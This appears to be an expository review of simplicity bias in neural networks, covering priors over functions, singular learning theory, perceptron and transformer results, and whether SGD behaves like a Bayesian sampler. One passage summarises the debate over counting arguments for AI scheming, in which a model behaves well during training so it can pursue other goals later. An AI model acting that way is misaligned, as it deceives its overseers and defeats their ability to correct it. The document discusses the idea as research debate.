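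Buzaglo and colleagues use this to bound how much data guess-and-check needs. This procedure draws random weights repeatedly until the network fits all the training examples. If the teacher labels every example correctly with one of two labels, the accepted network has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when the number of examples exceeds

[−ln P(f) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

The procedure would find f itself after about 1/P(f) guesses on average, so it effectively chooses from a list of about that many functions, drawn before it sees the data. A function with an error rate of at least ε fits N random examples with probability at most e^(−εN). When N is large enough to make this probability much smaller than P(f), the list is unlikely to contain a function that has such a high error rate and still fits all the examples. The formal proof must also account for variation in the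 number of guesses, and it requires P(f) to be below 1/2 and δ to be below 1/5.

If each weight can take four values, about 2,000 examples are enough to guarantee 90% accuracy with 95% confidence for the three-unit function in the table. A standard bound that counts all 1,201 weights would require about 16,700 examples.

The theorem gives no upper limit on the probability of any particular complex function. Most functions must be rare, since there are so many and their probabilities add up to 1, but the proof doesn't rule out a common function that needs every unit. The theorem's practical value also depends on whether a narrow teacher exists. For the bound to match the actual error rate of ResNet18, an image classifier, which is about 30% on the ImageNet collection, there would have to be a teacher with an eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 parameters. Nobody has found such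 a teacher, and Buzaglo and colleagues note that standard training might fail to find it even if it exists.

They also prove a version for continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer. No random draw then matches the teacher exactly, so the proof requires every training example to lie some distance from the boundaries where the teacher's units or its answer change. With generic random data, that distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, and the bound was no better than the one for weights that take one of Q values.

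### Random formulas

Berchenko (2024) obtains a similar result for a different architecture in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*. The map's inputs are large tree-shaped formulas, with "and" or "or" gates at the branching points and variables or their negations at the ends. Berchenko draws a tree shape uniformly and labels it at random. The formula "a or (a and T)" equals a for any subtree T, so the size and contents of T can vary without changing the function.

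The complexity L of a function is the number of gates in the smallest tree that computes it. Hanno Lefmann and Petr Savický proved in 1997 that a large random tree on n variables computes the function with probability at least ¼ × (1/(8n))^L. With four variables, each extra gate reduces this lower bound by a factor of 32, or five bits.

Berchenko then considers guess-and-check with random trees and s training examples. For a chosen accuracy a between 50% and 100%, the accepted tree predicts new cases with accuracy above a as n grows, provided that L is at most b × s / ln n, where b is any positive constant below −ln(a). *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* points out that this proof and the one by Buzaglo and colleagues both treat the procedure as a choice from about 1/P(f) functions.

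Berchenko illustrates the theorem with black-and-white images of 784 pixels and a million training examples, and estimates that it allows functions of about 350,000 gates. This estimate uses base-10 logarithms and leaves out b. The proof requires natural logarithms, and with these the bound guarantees 90% accuracy only for functions of up to about 12,000 gates. That is still a large formula, but whether a useful image classifier fits into it is as uncertain as whether the narrow teacher exists.

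### How layers lose distinctions

A second mechanism comes from composition, where each layer's output feeds into the next. *Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions* counts the weight settings that give a function f. For each way of writing f as a chain of layer functions, we multiply the numbers of weight settings that give each layer's function, then add these products over all such chains. A function that can be built in many ways therefore has more weight settings than one that can be built in few.

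Fink solved this exactly for machines made of layers of random logic rules, of which the example in the first section is the smallest interesting case. With k inputs, a rule's truth table has ℓ = 2^k rows. Suppose we insert a layer of k random rules between the inputs and an existing machine. For any combination of inputs, the new rules produce k random bits, and these bits pick out one row of the old machine's table. Each row of the new table is therefore a copy of a randomly chosen row of the old one. If the old table has i 1s, the probability that the new one has j is

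A(i → j) = C(ℓ, j) × (i/ℓ)^j × (1 − i/ℓ)^(ℓ−j),

where C(ℓ, j) is the number of ways to choose j rows out of ℓ. With one input there are only two rows, and a table with a single 1 becomes constant half the time. With two inputs, the probabilities in units of 1/256 are as follows.

| 1s in the old table | 0 in the new | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 81 | 108 | 54 | 12 | 1 |
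| 2 | 16 | 64 | 96 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 54 | 108 | 81 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 256 |

A constant table stays constant, because copying rows can't bring back a value that has disappeared. Every other table has some chance of becoming constant at each step, so the probability of having reached "always true" or "always false" grows with each step.

We can recover the 680 picks for "always true" from this table. A single random rule has zero, one, two, three or four 1s with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Multiplying the numerators by the last column and adding the results gives 4 × 1 + 6 × 16 + 4 × 81 + 1 × 256 = 680, out of 16 × 256 = 4,096. The other counts follow the same way.

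| Rule | Number of such rules | Picks for each, one hidden layer | Probability of each | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true, always false | 2 | 680 | 16.6% | 24.9% | 31.2% |
| "And" and "or" types | 8 | 216 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Copy or negate one input | 4 | 168 | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| "Exactly one of" (XOR) and its opposite | 2 | 168 | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

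The probability that this machine produces a rule depends only on how many 1s the rule's table has. "Copy a" and XOR are therefore equally likely at every depth, although the shortest formula for XOR using only "and", "or" and "not" has length four. "Copy a" is less likely than "a and b", which has a longer formula. So the machine is biased towards unbalanced tables, which are simple by the entropy measure, but not towards short programs.

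The tie follows from how we choose the random parts. Choosing rules uniformly makes every row of their tables equivalent, so shuffling the rows of an output doesn't change its probability. Neural network units are more restricted, because a unit that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold can't compute XOR by itself. If we remove XOR and its opposite from the 16 rules, 14³ = 2,744 picks remain, and the tie disappears. Each copying or negating rule comes from 128 picks, but XOR comes from only 16. So the kinds of function that composition produces most often depend on what a single layer can compute.

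Fink's solution also shows how the bias changes with depth. As we add layers, two things happen at different speeds. Among the tables that aren't constant, the number of 1s spreads out until every number is about equally likely. More slowly, the constants absorb all the probability. In between, a particular table with w 1s has probability close to

1 / [(ℓ + 1) × C(ℓ, w)].

The negative logarithm of this probability is the number of bits needed to state w and then identify the table among those with w 1s. On a graph of log probability against this number of bits, the points fall on a line of slope −1, as with the coding theorem.

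Even so, the typical output at this depth isn't simple. With eight inputs, a truth table has 256 bits, and half of all draws give a table with between 64 and 192 ones. Specifying such a table takes at least 212 bits, compared with a maximum of about 260.

Constant functions become dominant at a critical depth that grows in proportion to 2^k. With two inputs, they already have half the total probability after two hidden layers. With eight inputs, they reach half at about 350 layers, according to Fink's approximation. Far beyond the critical depth, the machine's output almost never depends on its inputs, so its simplicity is useless for learning.

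Berchenko describes a similar effect in very narrow, deep networks without biases, whose units replace negative sums with 0. If all of a layer's weights are negative and none of its inputs are, it outputs only 0s, and so does every later layer. With two units per layer, the chance of this at a given layer is at least 1 in 16, so after 50 such layers at least 96% of random networks compute the constant 0. With ten units, the chance that all 100 weights of a layer are negative is negligible. Berchenko thinks a different mechanism operates in wide networks, where each output sums a great many random terms, which by the central limit theorem makes the network a random function of a well-understood kind.

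### Volumes instead of counts

When weights are continuous, every function has infinitely many settings or none, so we have to compare the volumes of weight space that produce each function. We can sometimes change weights without changing the function even when the network uses all of them. For a unit that replaces negative sums with 0, we can double the incoming weights and the bias and halve the outgoing weights, and the network still computes the same function. In episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet calls this kind of symmetry uninteresting if it is the only one, since every network with such units has it. He is interested in the fact that different regions of weight space have different symmetries.

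Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures the combined effect of all these free directions. It considers the volume V(ε) of weights whose loss, a measure of prediction error, exceeds the lowest possible value by at most ε. For smooth enough models and small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the multiplicity m is a whole number that adds a smaller correction. Four example losses, each with two weights between −1 and 1, show what λ depends on.

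| Loss | Share of settings with loss below 10^−4 | Below 10^−6 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.008% | 0.00008% | 1 |
| w₁² | 1% | 0.1% | 1/2 |
| (w₁w₂)² | 5.6% | 0.8% | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ | 10% | 3.2% | 1/4 |

In the first row, both weights matter and each contributes 1/2. If every weight in a network with d weights did the same, λ would be d/2. In the second row, w₂ is unused and contributes nothing. The third row is the loss for a unit that should be silent, with incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂. Both weights are used, but only one needs to be near zero, so silencing a unit constrains the weights less than in the earlier count, where the outgoing weight had to be 0. In the last row, changing w₁ near its best value affects the loss so little that w₁ contributes only 1/4.

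Specifying weights precisely enough for a tolerance of ε takes about λ × log₂(1/ε) bits, plus a constant that depends on c. The learning coefficient λ is therefore the rate at which the number of bits grows with log₂(1/ε), not the number of bits itself. If λ is 100, making the tolerance a thousand times smaller adds about 1,000 bits.

A smaller λ guarantees a larger volume only when the tolerance is small enough. For example, 0.001 × ε^(1/2) is smaller than ε until ε falls below one in a million. Real networks may never reach tolerances small enough for the exponent to determine which volume is larger. For this reason, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues against relying too heavily on the limiting case and in favour of using terms from physics to describe the quantities researchers observe.

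### Whether volume is a description length

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects λ to code length through a theorem about sending n data points. The sender transmits a model, then the data encoded with that model. This takes about λ × log₂ n more bits than sending the data encoded with the true distribution. For a model with 1,000 weights, a λ of 100 and a million data points, that is about 2,000 extra bits, against 10,000 if every weight contributed 1/2 to λ. The theorem assumes independent data from a distribution that the model can represent exactly.

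To build the code, the sender chooses a finite set of models, spaced according to a tolerance of about 1/n, and gives each one a codeword of length

log₂(volume of all weights / volume of weights close to this model).

This is the ideal codeword length −log₂ P, with a share of the volume as the probability. Any probability distribution gives such a code, so λ × log₂ n can be called a description length. But this code gives short codewords to models with large volumes by design, so the claim that networks favour functions with short descriptions is true by definition under it. In the same way, frequency automatically agreed with complexity when both came from the same Turing machines. We learn something about the world from the claim only if the volumes also agree with an independent measure of complexity.

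Urdshals and colleagues tested one such measure, how coarsely they could round a model's weights. They took Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at different points in training and found the fewest values each weight could be rounded to while keeping the increase in loss below 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed more values, and the relation was nearly linear over a long stretch of training. The theory predicts a linear relation between λ and the bits per weight, the logarithm of the number of values, so the result supports the direction of the effect more than the exact formula. The true λ of these models is unknown, and the estimates depend on the settings of the estimation method.

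The more ambitious claim is that volume corresponds to program length on a universal machine. *From SLT to AIT* (AIT is algorithmic information theory) starts from programs of a fixed length, in which the bits left over after a short program are "garbage bits" that can take any value. If the shortest program for a task has K bits, a uniform draw therefore finds an equivalent program with probability at least 2^−K. The post then proves a matching result for a predictor that averages over a network's random weights, updated on the data by Bayes's rule. The predictor's total error exceeds that of any function the network can compute by at most a chosen tolerance plus the logarithm of a volume ratio. This logarithmic term takes the place of program length, and the bound doesn't assume that new inputs resemble the old ones.

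For the two kinds of description length to agree up to a constant, each system would have to be able to imitate the other while adding only a fixed amount of description length. A universal machine can simulate a network, but according to the post, some network architectures can't simulate a universal machine, because its definition of a network also covers a family of polynomials, which can't run programs. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can imitate a computer with limited memory and time, but a proof for them was harder than expected.

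Even for programs, λ depends on error tolerance as well as length. Two programs of the same length can give the same output, yet one may keep working when some of its bits are occasionally misread while the other fails. If we describe each bit by a continuous probability of error, an error-tolerant bit resembles w₁ in the last row of the table and contributes less than 1/2 to λ. A preference for low λ is therefore partly a preference for robustness.

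*K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* proposes redefining simplicity so that a function with very many programs counts as simple even if none of them is short. This makes little difference on a universal machine, because the coding theorem implies that such a function also has a short program, up to a constant. For a network, the new definition calls a function simple because it has a large volume, so explaining the large volume by the function's simplicity is circular again.

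### Counting functions or counting weight settings

Berchenko's trees show how much depends on what we count. Suppose a rule has 10 inputs, and therefore a table of 1,024 rows, and we have seen 100 of them. Then 2^924 rules agree with those 100 rows, and fewer than one in a hundred million of these rules is right on more than 60% of the remaining rows. If we picked one of them at random, we would almost certainly learn nothing about the unseen rows.

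Now suppose the true rule is "a and b and c", which needs two gates, and we draw random trees until one fits 100 randomly chosen examples. A large random tree computes the true rule at least once in 25,600 draws. A rule that is right on at most 80% of inputs fits all 100 examples only about twice in ten billion draws, so our chance of accepting such a rule before the true one is about five in a million. The set of rules that fit is much the same in both cases, but the first count weights every rule equally, while the second weights every tree equally.

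A dispute in AI safety was partly about this difference. Some researchers worry about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training only so it can pursue other goals later. One argument for expecting it is that far more possible goals would lead a model to scheme than not. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered that the same reasoning would prove that networks can't generalise, because most functions that fit the training data fail on new data. Networks do generalise, so Belrose and Pope concluded that such counts are not evidence.

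Critics replied that this comparison counts functions, whereas random weights produce each function with a probability proportional to the share of weight settings that give it. They argued that counting settings can correctly favour functions that generalise. Their reply supports counting arguments in general, but supporters of the argument for scheming would then need to estimate how much of weight space scheming models occupy, which a count of possible goals doesn't provide.

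## Measuring the bias in untrained networks

If a network is small enough, we can test it by sampling, as we would any other generator. We repeatedly draw a full set of random weights, run the untrained network on every possible input, and record the outputs as a truth table. The fraction of draws that produce a function f estimates P(f), the share of weight space that f occupies. We then plot P(f) against the complexity of f's truth table. Researchers call P(f) the prior over functions because it describes the network before training.

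In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) ran this experiment on a network with seven one-bit inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. It has 2,001 weights, including biases. Seven bits can form 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. The researchers drew 100 million sets of weights uniformly from a fixed range. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of getting any function twice would be less than one in 10^22. Instead, some functions came up many times, and the highest probability at each level of Lempel–Ziv complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose.

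The network can also compute the functions that random weights almost never produce. Valle Pérez and his co-authors trained it to reproduce 1,000 randomly picked tables, and it succeeded every time.

Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted the upper edge of the points with a slope a of about 0.38 and an offset near 0. At a complexity of about 70, the fitted line reaches a probability of one in 100 million, the smallest value measurable with this many draws. Irregular tables of 128 bits score around 150, so the graph covers only the simpler half of the range. Dingle and colleagues' formula predicts a slope roughly twice as steep, so the fit is evidence of a bias but doesn't confirm that slope. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same pattern in every architecture they tried and with several other complexity measures, including entropy and the length of the shortest formula for the table.

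The method doesn't extend far beyond seven inputs. Each extra input squares the number of functions, so ten inputs already allow about 10^308.

### Perceptrons and the number of 1s

For the simplest network, some of these probabilities have an exact formula. A perceptron is a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) starts with perceptrons whose threshold is fixed at zero. With two inputs, a and b, there are only two weights, so we can list every case. We draw both weights from the same bell-shaped distribution centred on zero.

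| Weight of a | Weight of b | Larger in size | Function | 1s in its table | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Either | Always false | 0 | 1/4 |
| Positive | Negative | b | a and not b | 1 | 1/8 |
| Negative | Positive | a | b and not a | 1 | 1/8 |
| Positive | Negative | a | Copy a | 2 | 1/8 |
| Negative | Positive | b | Copy b | 2 | 1/8 |
| Positive | Positive | Either | a or b | 3 | 1/4 |

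Each possible number of 1s has a total probability of 1/4. The 2019 theorem extends this to n inputs, where every number of 1s from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability exactly 2^−n. The theorem holds for any weight distribution that stays the same when we reverse the sign of any one weight.

To prove this, we fix the sizes of the weights and vary only their signs. All 2^n patterns of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different number of 1s. In the table, if the weight of a is larger in size, the patterns ++, +−, −+ and −− give three, two, one and zero 1s.

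With seven inputs, a random perceptron's truth table is equally likely to have any number of 1s from 0 to 127, so each number has a probability of 1/128. "Always false" is the only function with no 1s, so its probability is 1/128. Perceptrons can produce seven functions with a single 1, and these average 1/896 each. Far more functions have about 64 1s, so each of those is much rarer on average. If we picked truth tables uniformly, "always false" would have a probability of 2^−128, and nearly every table would have between 40 and 88 1s. About 62% of random perceptrons fall outside that range.

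This theorem proves that perceptrons are biased, which the argument of Dingle and colleagues leaves open because their upper bound also holds for maps with no bias. The theorem also connects the bias to formula length. A formula can list either the rows where the answer is 1 or the rows where it is 0, so a very unbalanced table always has a fairly short formula.

But the theorem concerns only the number of 1s, so the bias could be entirely towards unbalanced tables, as in Fink's layered machines. To check this, the 2019 study compared functions with the same number of 1s. It often found a further preference among them, which in some cases clearly favoured tables with lower Lempel–Ziv complexity. This part of the bias is less dependable, since it can change with the shape of the weight distribution.

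A perceptron can't compute most Boolean functions, so the result doesn't automatically apply to larger networks. The same study proved that in infinitely wide networks, each added layer of ReLU units (which replace negative sums with 0) strengthens the bias toward unbalanced tables.

### How many bits must flip to change the answer

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, used a different standard of simplicity. They considered networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes, and asked how many bits we have to flip before a string changes class. For very wide ReLU networks with random weights, they proved that the average distance from a string to the nearest string in the other class is at least about

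√(n / (2π ln n)).

If we instead flip bits in random order, the number of flips needed grows in proportion to n. In simulations with two hidden layers, it was about n/3.

| Bits in the input | Fewest flips that change the class | Random flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 330 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 3,300 |

For a function picked uniformly at random, changing an input's class takes very few flips, however long the input is. Each neighbouring string has an even chance of being in the other class, so there is almost always a single flip that changes the class, and flipping at random takes two flips on average.

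A rough calculation gives similar growth rates. Suppose the network's output, before we reduce it to a class, has a typical size of 1. Flipping one bit changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of at most about 2/√n. The changes from randomly chosen flips partly cancel, so h flips change the output by about 2√(h/n), which reaches 1 when h is n/4. If we instead choose the most effective flips, each changes the output by about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, all in the same direction. A total change of 1 then takes only about √(n / (8 ln n)) flips, close to the proven value.

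Parity changes its output whenever a single input bit flips. De Palma and colleagues conclude that its probability shrinks exponentially as the number of input bits, n, grows, even though it has a short program. A short program therefore isn't enough to make a function common in these networks. Parity could still be more likely than a particular irregular function, because there are 2^(2^n) functions and their average probability is far smaller than anything that shrinks only exponentially with n.

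The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and the simulations matched it once inputs had about 100 bits or more. The seven-bit experiments used much shorter inputs, so they and the proof support each other only loosely.

Using a different activation function leaves the growth rates the same, but it can make the factor in front exponentially small in the number of layers. This happens with tanh, a smooth function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, when the weights have certain sizes. A deep tanh network can then change its answer after very few flips.

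### Turning the bias up and down

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the simplicity bias of tanh networks by changing the size of their weights. Earlier studies, including their own, could show that networks had a simplicity bias but couldn't change it much, so it was hard to rule out that some other property made networks generalise. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number rescales the output without changing its sign. In a tanh network, larger weights push units towards −1 or 1, so a small difference between two inputs can switch a unit from one end to the other.

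Physicists call the two kinds of behaviour ordered and chaotic. Differences between similar inputs shrink as they pass through the layers in the ordered regime and grow in the chaotic regime. If each layer doubled the squared difference, for example, ten layers would multiply it by about a thousand.

The networks had seven inputs, like the 2018 networks, but ten layers of 40 units. Mingard and colleagues drew the weights from a bell-shaped distribution, varied its standard deviation from 1 to 8, and took 10^8 samples. The preference for individual simple functions weakened as the standard deviation increased, except in networks with ReLU units, where it barely changed.

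They also measured the complexity distribution P(K), the total probability of all functions with complexity K. At scale 1, it was nearly flat, so draws were spread over the whole range of complexity. At scale 8, complex functions dominated the draws.

The simplest functions were still strongly favoured at scale 8, where Mingard and colleagues estimate that each was about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. The average probability is 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39, so each of the simplest functions has a probability of about 3 × 10^−14. They would almost certainly never appear in 10^8 draws, so the 10^25 estimate can't come from counting them.

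An idealised model shows why even an advantage of 10^25 is too small to make most draws simple. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 128 bits, there are 2^K functions at level K, and each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK). An α of 1 gives the balanced example from the section on typical outputs, in which every level is equally likely. The advantage of 10^25 is about 2^83, and spreading it over 128 bits gives an α of about 0.65. The number of functions then grows faster than their probability falls, so the total probability of each level doubles about every three bits, and nine draws in ten come from the ten most complex levels.

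| | Scale 1 | Scale 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A given simple function against a given complex one | Simple one far more likely | Simple one far more likely |
| α in the idealised version | About 1 | About 0.65 |
| Complexity of the draws | Spread over the whole range | Mostly near the maximum |

Both networks therefore have a pointwise bias towards simple functions, but random draws from the second are mostly complex. The 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* described the bias at scale 8 as weaker. The published version makes the distinction clearer by calling the bias strong, but not strong enough to offset the growing number of complex functions.

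Even at scale 1, the typical draw isn't simple in absolute terms. Mingard and colleagues plotted the functions in order of probability next to a version of Zipf's law,

P(f) = 1 / (128 ln 2 × rank).

On this line the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and each doubling of the rank adds the same total probability, 1/128. Half of all draws would therefore be functions ranked below the top 2^64. Only about one draw in seven would be a function common enough to appear ten times in 10^8 samples. If the network follows the line throughout, the functions whose probabilities we can measure accurately account for a small minority of its draws.

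The draws at scale 1 are still much simpler than uniformly picked tables. Mingard and colleagues couldn't make the bias much stronger than at scale 1.

After training, the networks that started at scale 8 made more errors on simple targets. However, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) found that some training procedures almost erase the effect of the initial scale.

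#### Functions known only on a sample of images

The 2025 study repeated part of the experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Because a network can't be run on every possible image, the study identified each function by its outputs on 1,000 images. It measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, an estimate of how densely the boundaries between classes are packed around the images. In 20,000 draws, raising the weight scale from 1 to 2 made complex functions much more common.

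This agrees with the seven-bit result, but the evidence is weaker. Two networks that assign the same labels to the 1,000 images count as the same function even if they differ on every other image. And even with only two classes, there are about 10^301 ways to label 1,000 images, so 20,000 draws can show how complex a typical draw is but not which individual functions are likely.

### Designs that favour complex functions

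Teney and colleagues asked which parts of a network cause the bias. They drew random weights for many architectures and compared the average complexity of the resulting functions, mostly using the greyscale pictures and the three measures described earlier.

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Lower |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's numbers to a standard mean and spread | Lower |
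| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower |
| Number of units per layer, size of the biases | None |
| Tanh, sine and Gaussian activations | Higher, especially with more layers or larger weights |
| Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does | Higher |

Almost every random ReLU network had low complexity, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, sine and Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply as the weights grew or the network got deeper. Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size for all activations, because it rescales a layer's values before they reach the activation function.

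Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its first layer consists of sine waves with fixed frequencies, and its trainable weights set how much of each wave to add. With random weights, it produces pictures that look like white noise. It is still a neural network and can be trained in the usual way, so not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular partly because they favour the simple functions that real data often require.

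The finding that nearly all random ReLU networks are simple seems to conflict with the 2025 study, where the scale-1 networks behaved much like ReLU networks but produced functions of every complexity. However, the two studies used very different inputs. Neighbouring points in Teney and colleagues' pictures are close together, so any fairly smooth function gives them similar values and looks simple. With seven-bit inputs, distinct inputs differ by at least one full bit, so a function that is smooth between them can still have an irregular truth table.

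Teney and colleagues also measured a different kind of output, a number at each point, whereas a truth table records only which side of a threshold the number falls on. A function with continuous values almost never comes up twice, so its P(f) can't be estimated by counting, and their results concern typical outputs instead.

In these experiments, the shape of the weight distribution had less influence than the network's design. Uniform, Gaussian and long-tailed distributions gave similar results, but the overall size of the weights mattered greatly for some activations. A claim about random tanh networks therefore means little without the weight scale and the number of layers.

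### Text from untrained language models

Micah Goldblum and his co-authors reported in 2023 that language models with random weights tend to generate sequences of low complexity. Teney and colleagues confirmed this with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They drew new weights from the model's standard starting distribution, gave it one random token, and generated 100 more by always choosing the most probable token. They repeated this 1,000 times, measured the Lempel–Ziv complexity of each sequence, and found that the sequences were relatively simple.

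Changing the design had much the same effect as in the smaller networks. Replacing the usual activation function with ReLU lowered the average complexity, while tanh and sine raised it. Increasing the scaling factor after layer normalisation also raised the complexity, and adding layers magnified the differences. The curves for some activations had bumps that Teney and colleagues couldn't explain.

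The map in this experiment turns weights and a starting token into one sequence, and the simplicity of that sequence depends partly on how we choose tokens. An untrained model gives all its tokens nearly equal probabilities, so sampling from them would produce almost patternless text. Always choosing the most probable token applies a fixed rule to the text so far, which can easily lead to repetition. The result is therefore evidence about the functions inside a random transformer, the type of network that most language models use, rather than about text sampled from one in the ordinary way.

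### Transformers and insensitive strings

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that read a string of N bits and answer yes or no. They looked at how many strings are completely insensitive, meaning that flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged.

A transformer's attention layers compute weighted averages over all positions in the string. If the network's weights are bounded, a single bit contributes only about 1/N to each average, so its influence shrinks as the string gets longer. Layer normalisation can amplify that influence because it divides by the spread of a layer's numbers, which may be very small. Programmers usually add a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this constant and a minimum confidence required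 for every answer, any fixed setting of the weights computes a constant function once the string is long enough.

Without the constant, the amplification has no upper limit. But the weights that cause very large amplification occupy only a small part of weight space. For a transformer with L layers and D numbers per position, Kövér and colleagues prove that random weights give at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

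insensitive strings for all sufficiently large N, with probability 1. With 12 layers and 768 numbers per position, the size of the smallest GPT-2, the exponent is about 27.

A uniformly random function has one insensitive string on average, since each of the 2^N strings is insensitive with probability 2^−N. It has at least one about 63% of the time. The theorem therefore shows a bias, but it guarantees only a small share of insensitive strings. For N = 1,000 and an exponent of 27, the guarantee would cover about 10^81 of the 10^301 strings. The minimum N for the guarantee to apply is also unspecified. In experiments with four ways of drawing the initial weights, the bias was stronger than the theorem guarantees, with most sensitivities close to zero.

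Some functions, such as parity and copying the first bit, have no insensitive strings, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer. For long enough strings, random transformers compute either function with probability zero. Copying is a sharper exception than parity because it is simple by nearly every measure, with a very short program and an average sensitivity of only 1. The result is about random weights and very long strings, and Kövér and colleagues did train transformers to copy the first bit of strings of moderate length.

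The majority function, which outputs 1 when more than half the bits are 1, has a higher average sensitivity than copying, but it is sensitive only on nearly balanced strings, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. Transformers learned it reliably in the experiments, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that it occupies a positive share of weight space.

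## Judging what the bias explains about trained models

A network usually has far more weights than training examples. It can therefore compute an enormous number of functions that label every training example correctly, and most of them do no better than guessing on new cases. The results on random networks suggest a reason why trained networks still work on new data:

1. With random weights, a network is far more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one.
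2. Training picks among the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to P(f), their probability under random weights.
3. Trained networks therefore compute simple functions, which predict new cases well if the true rule is also simple.

Most of the dispute is about whether training follows P(f), because nobody trains a useful network by drawing weights at random. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights, calculates how the loss on a small batch of examples depends on each weight, and shifts all the weights slightly to lower that loss. It repeats this with other batches, many thousands of times.

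### Restricting the prior to functions that fit

Guess-and-check, which accepts the first random network that fits the training examples S, follows P(f) exactly. Bayes's rule gives the probability that the accepted network computes f:

P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits every example, and 0 otherwise.

Here P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit. The new distribution is called the posterior. The two-input perceptron from the previous section shows how the posterior changes with each new example.

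| Function | Prior | After learning that a = 1, b = 0 gives 1 | After also learning that a = 1, b = 1 gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always false | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| a and not b | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| b and not a | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy a | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Copy b | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| a or b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

"a or b" stays twice as likely as "copy a" throughout. The examples only remove functions, so any preference among the remaining ones comes from the prior.

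A preference for simple functions may still be too weak for training to find a simple rule. The idealised model from the previous section has 2^K functions at each complexity K up to 128 bits. Suppose the true rule has a complexity of 40 bits and we train on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. A function unrelated to the rule matches all 64 labels with probability 2^−64. Such functions account for nearly all of the prior, so their combined weight after training is about 2^−64.

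If P(f) is proportional to 2^−K, the true rule has a prior probability of about 2^−47 and outweighs all the unrelated functions combined by about 130,000 to 1. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−0.65K), as in the model of the networks with large weights, its prior probability is about 2^−73, and the unrelated functions outweigh it by about 500 to 1. Each further example halves their combined weight, so nine more would make the two weights about equal. The strength of bias needed for the true rule to outweigh the unrelated functions therefore depends on the amount of data.

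### Comparing gradient descent with the posterior

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured how closely SGD follows the posterior. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even digits in 10,000 MNIST images, and stopped each run as soon as the network labelled all of them correctly. They identified a network's function by its labels for 100 further images, so about 10^30 functions were possible. They repeated the training from a million random starts and counted how often each function came up.

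Guess-and-check would practically never find a network that fits 10,000 images, so the researchers estimated the posterior by drawing a million functions from a Gaussian process, a formula that describes infinitely wide random networks.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the draws from each method. Their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of 10^−30. The average error on the 100 images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with several variants of SGD and with film reviews, measurements of the ionosphere and images of clothing. The agreement became closer as they increased the number of training images from 1,000 to 20,000.

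They explain the match between SGD and the Gaussian process by the huge differences in volume between functions. If one function fills vastly more of weight space than another, training is also likely to reach it from many more starting points. This argument should fail when the volumes are less unequal. As expected, when they randomised 20% of the training labels, the posterior became less biased and the match was much weaker. The average error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's draws but only 24.3% of SGD's. The close match on clean data therefore applies to strongly biased systems and can break down with other training data.

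The posterior in the main comparison also differs from guess-and-check because, for mathematical convenience, Mingard and colleagues required outputs close to −1 or 1, whereas guess-and-check needs only the right sign. The match was looser in tests that used only the sign, and they suggest that a further approximation may be the cause.

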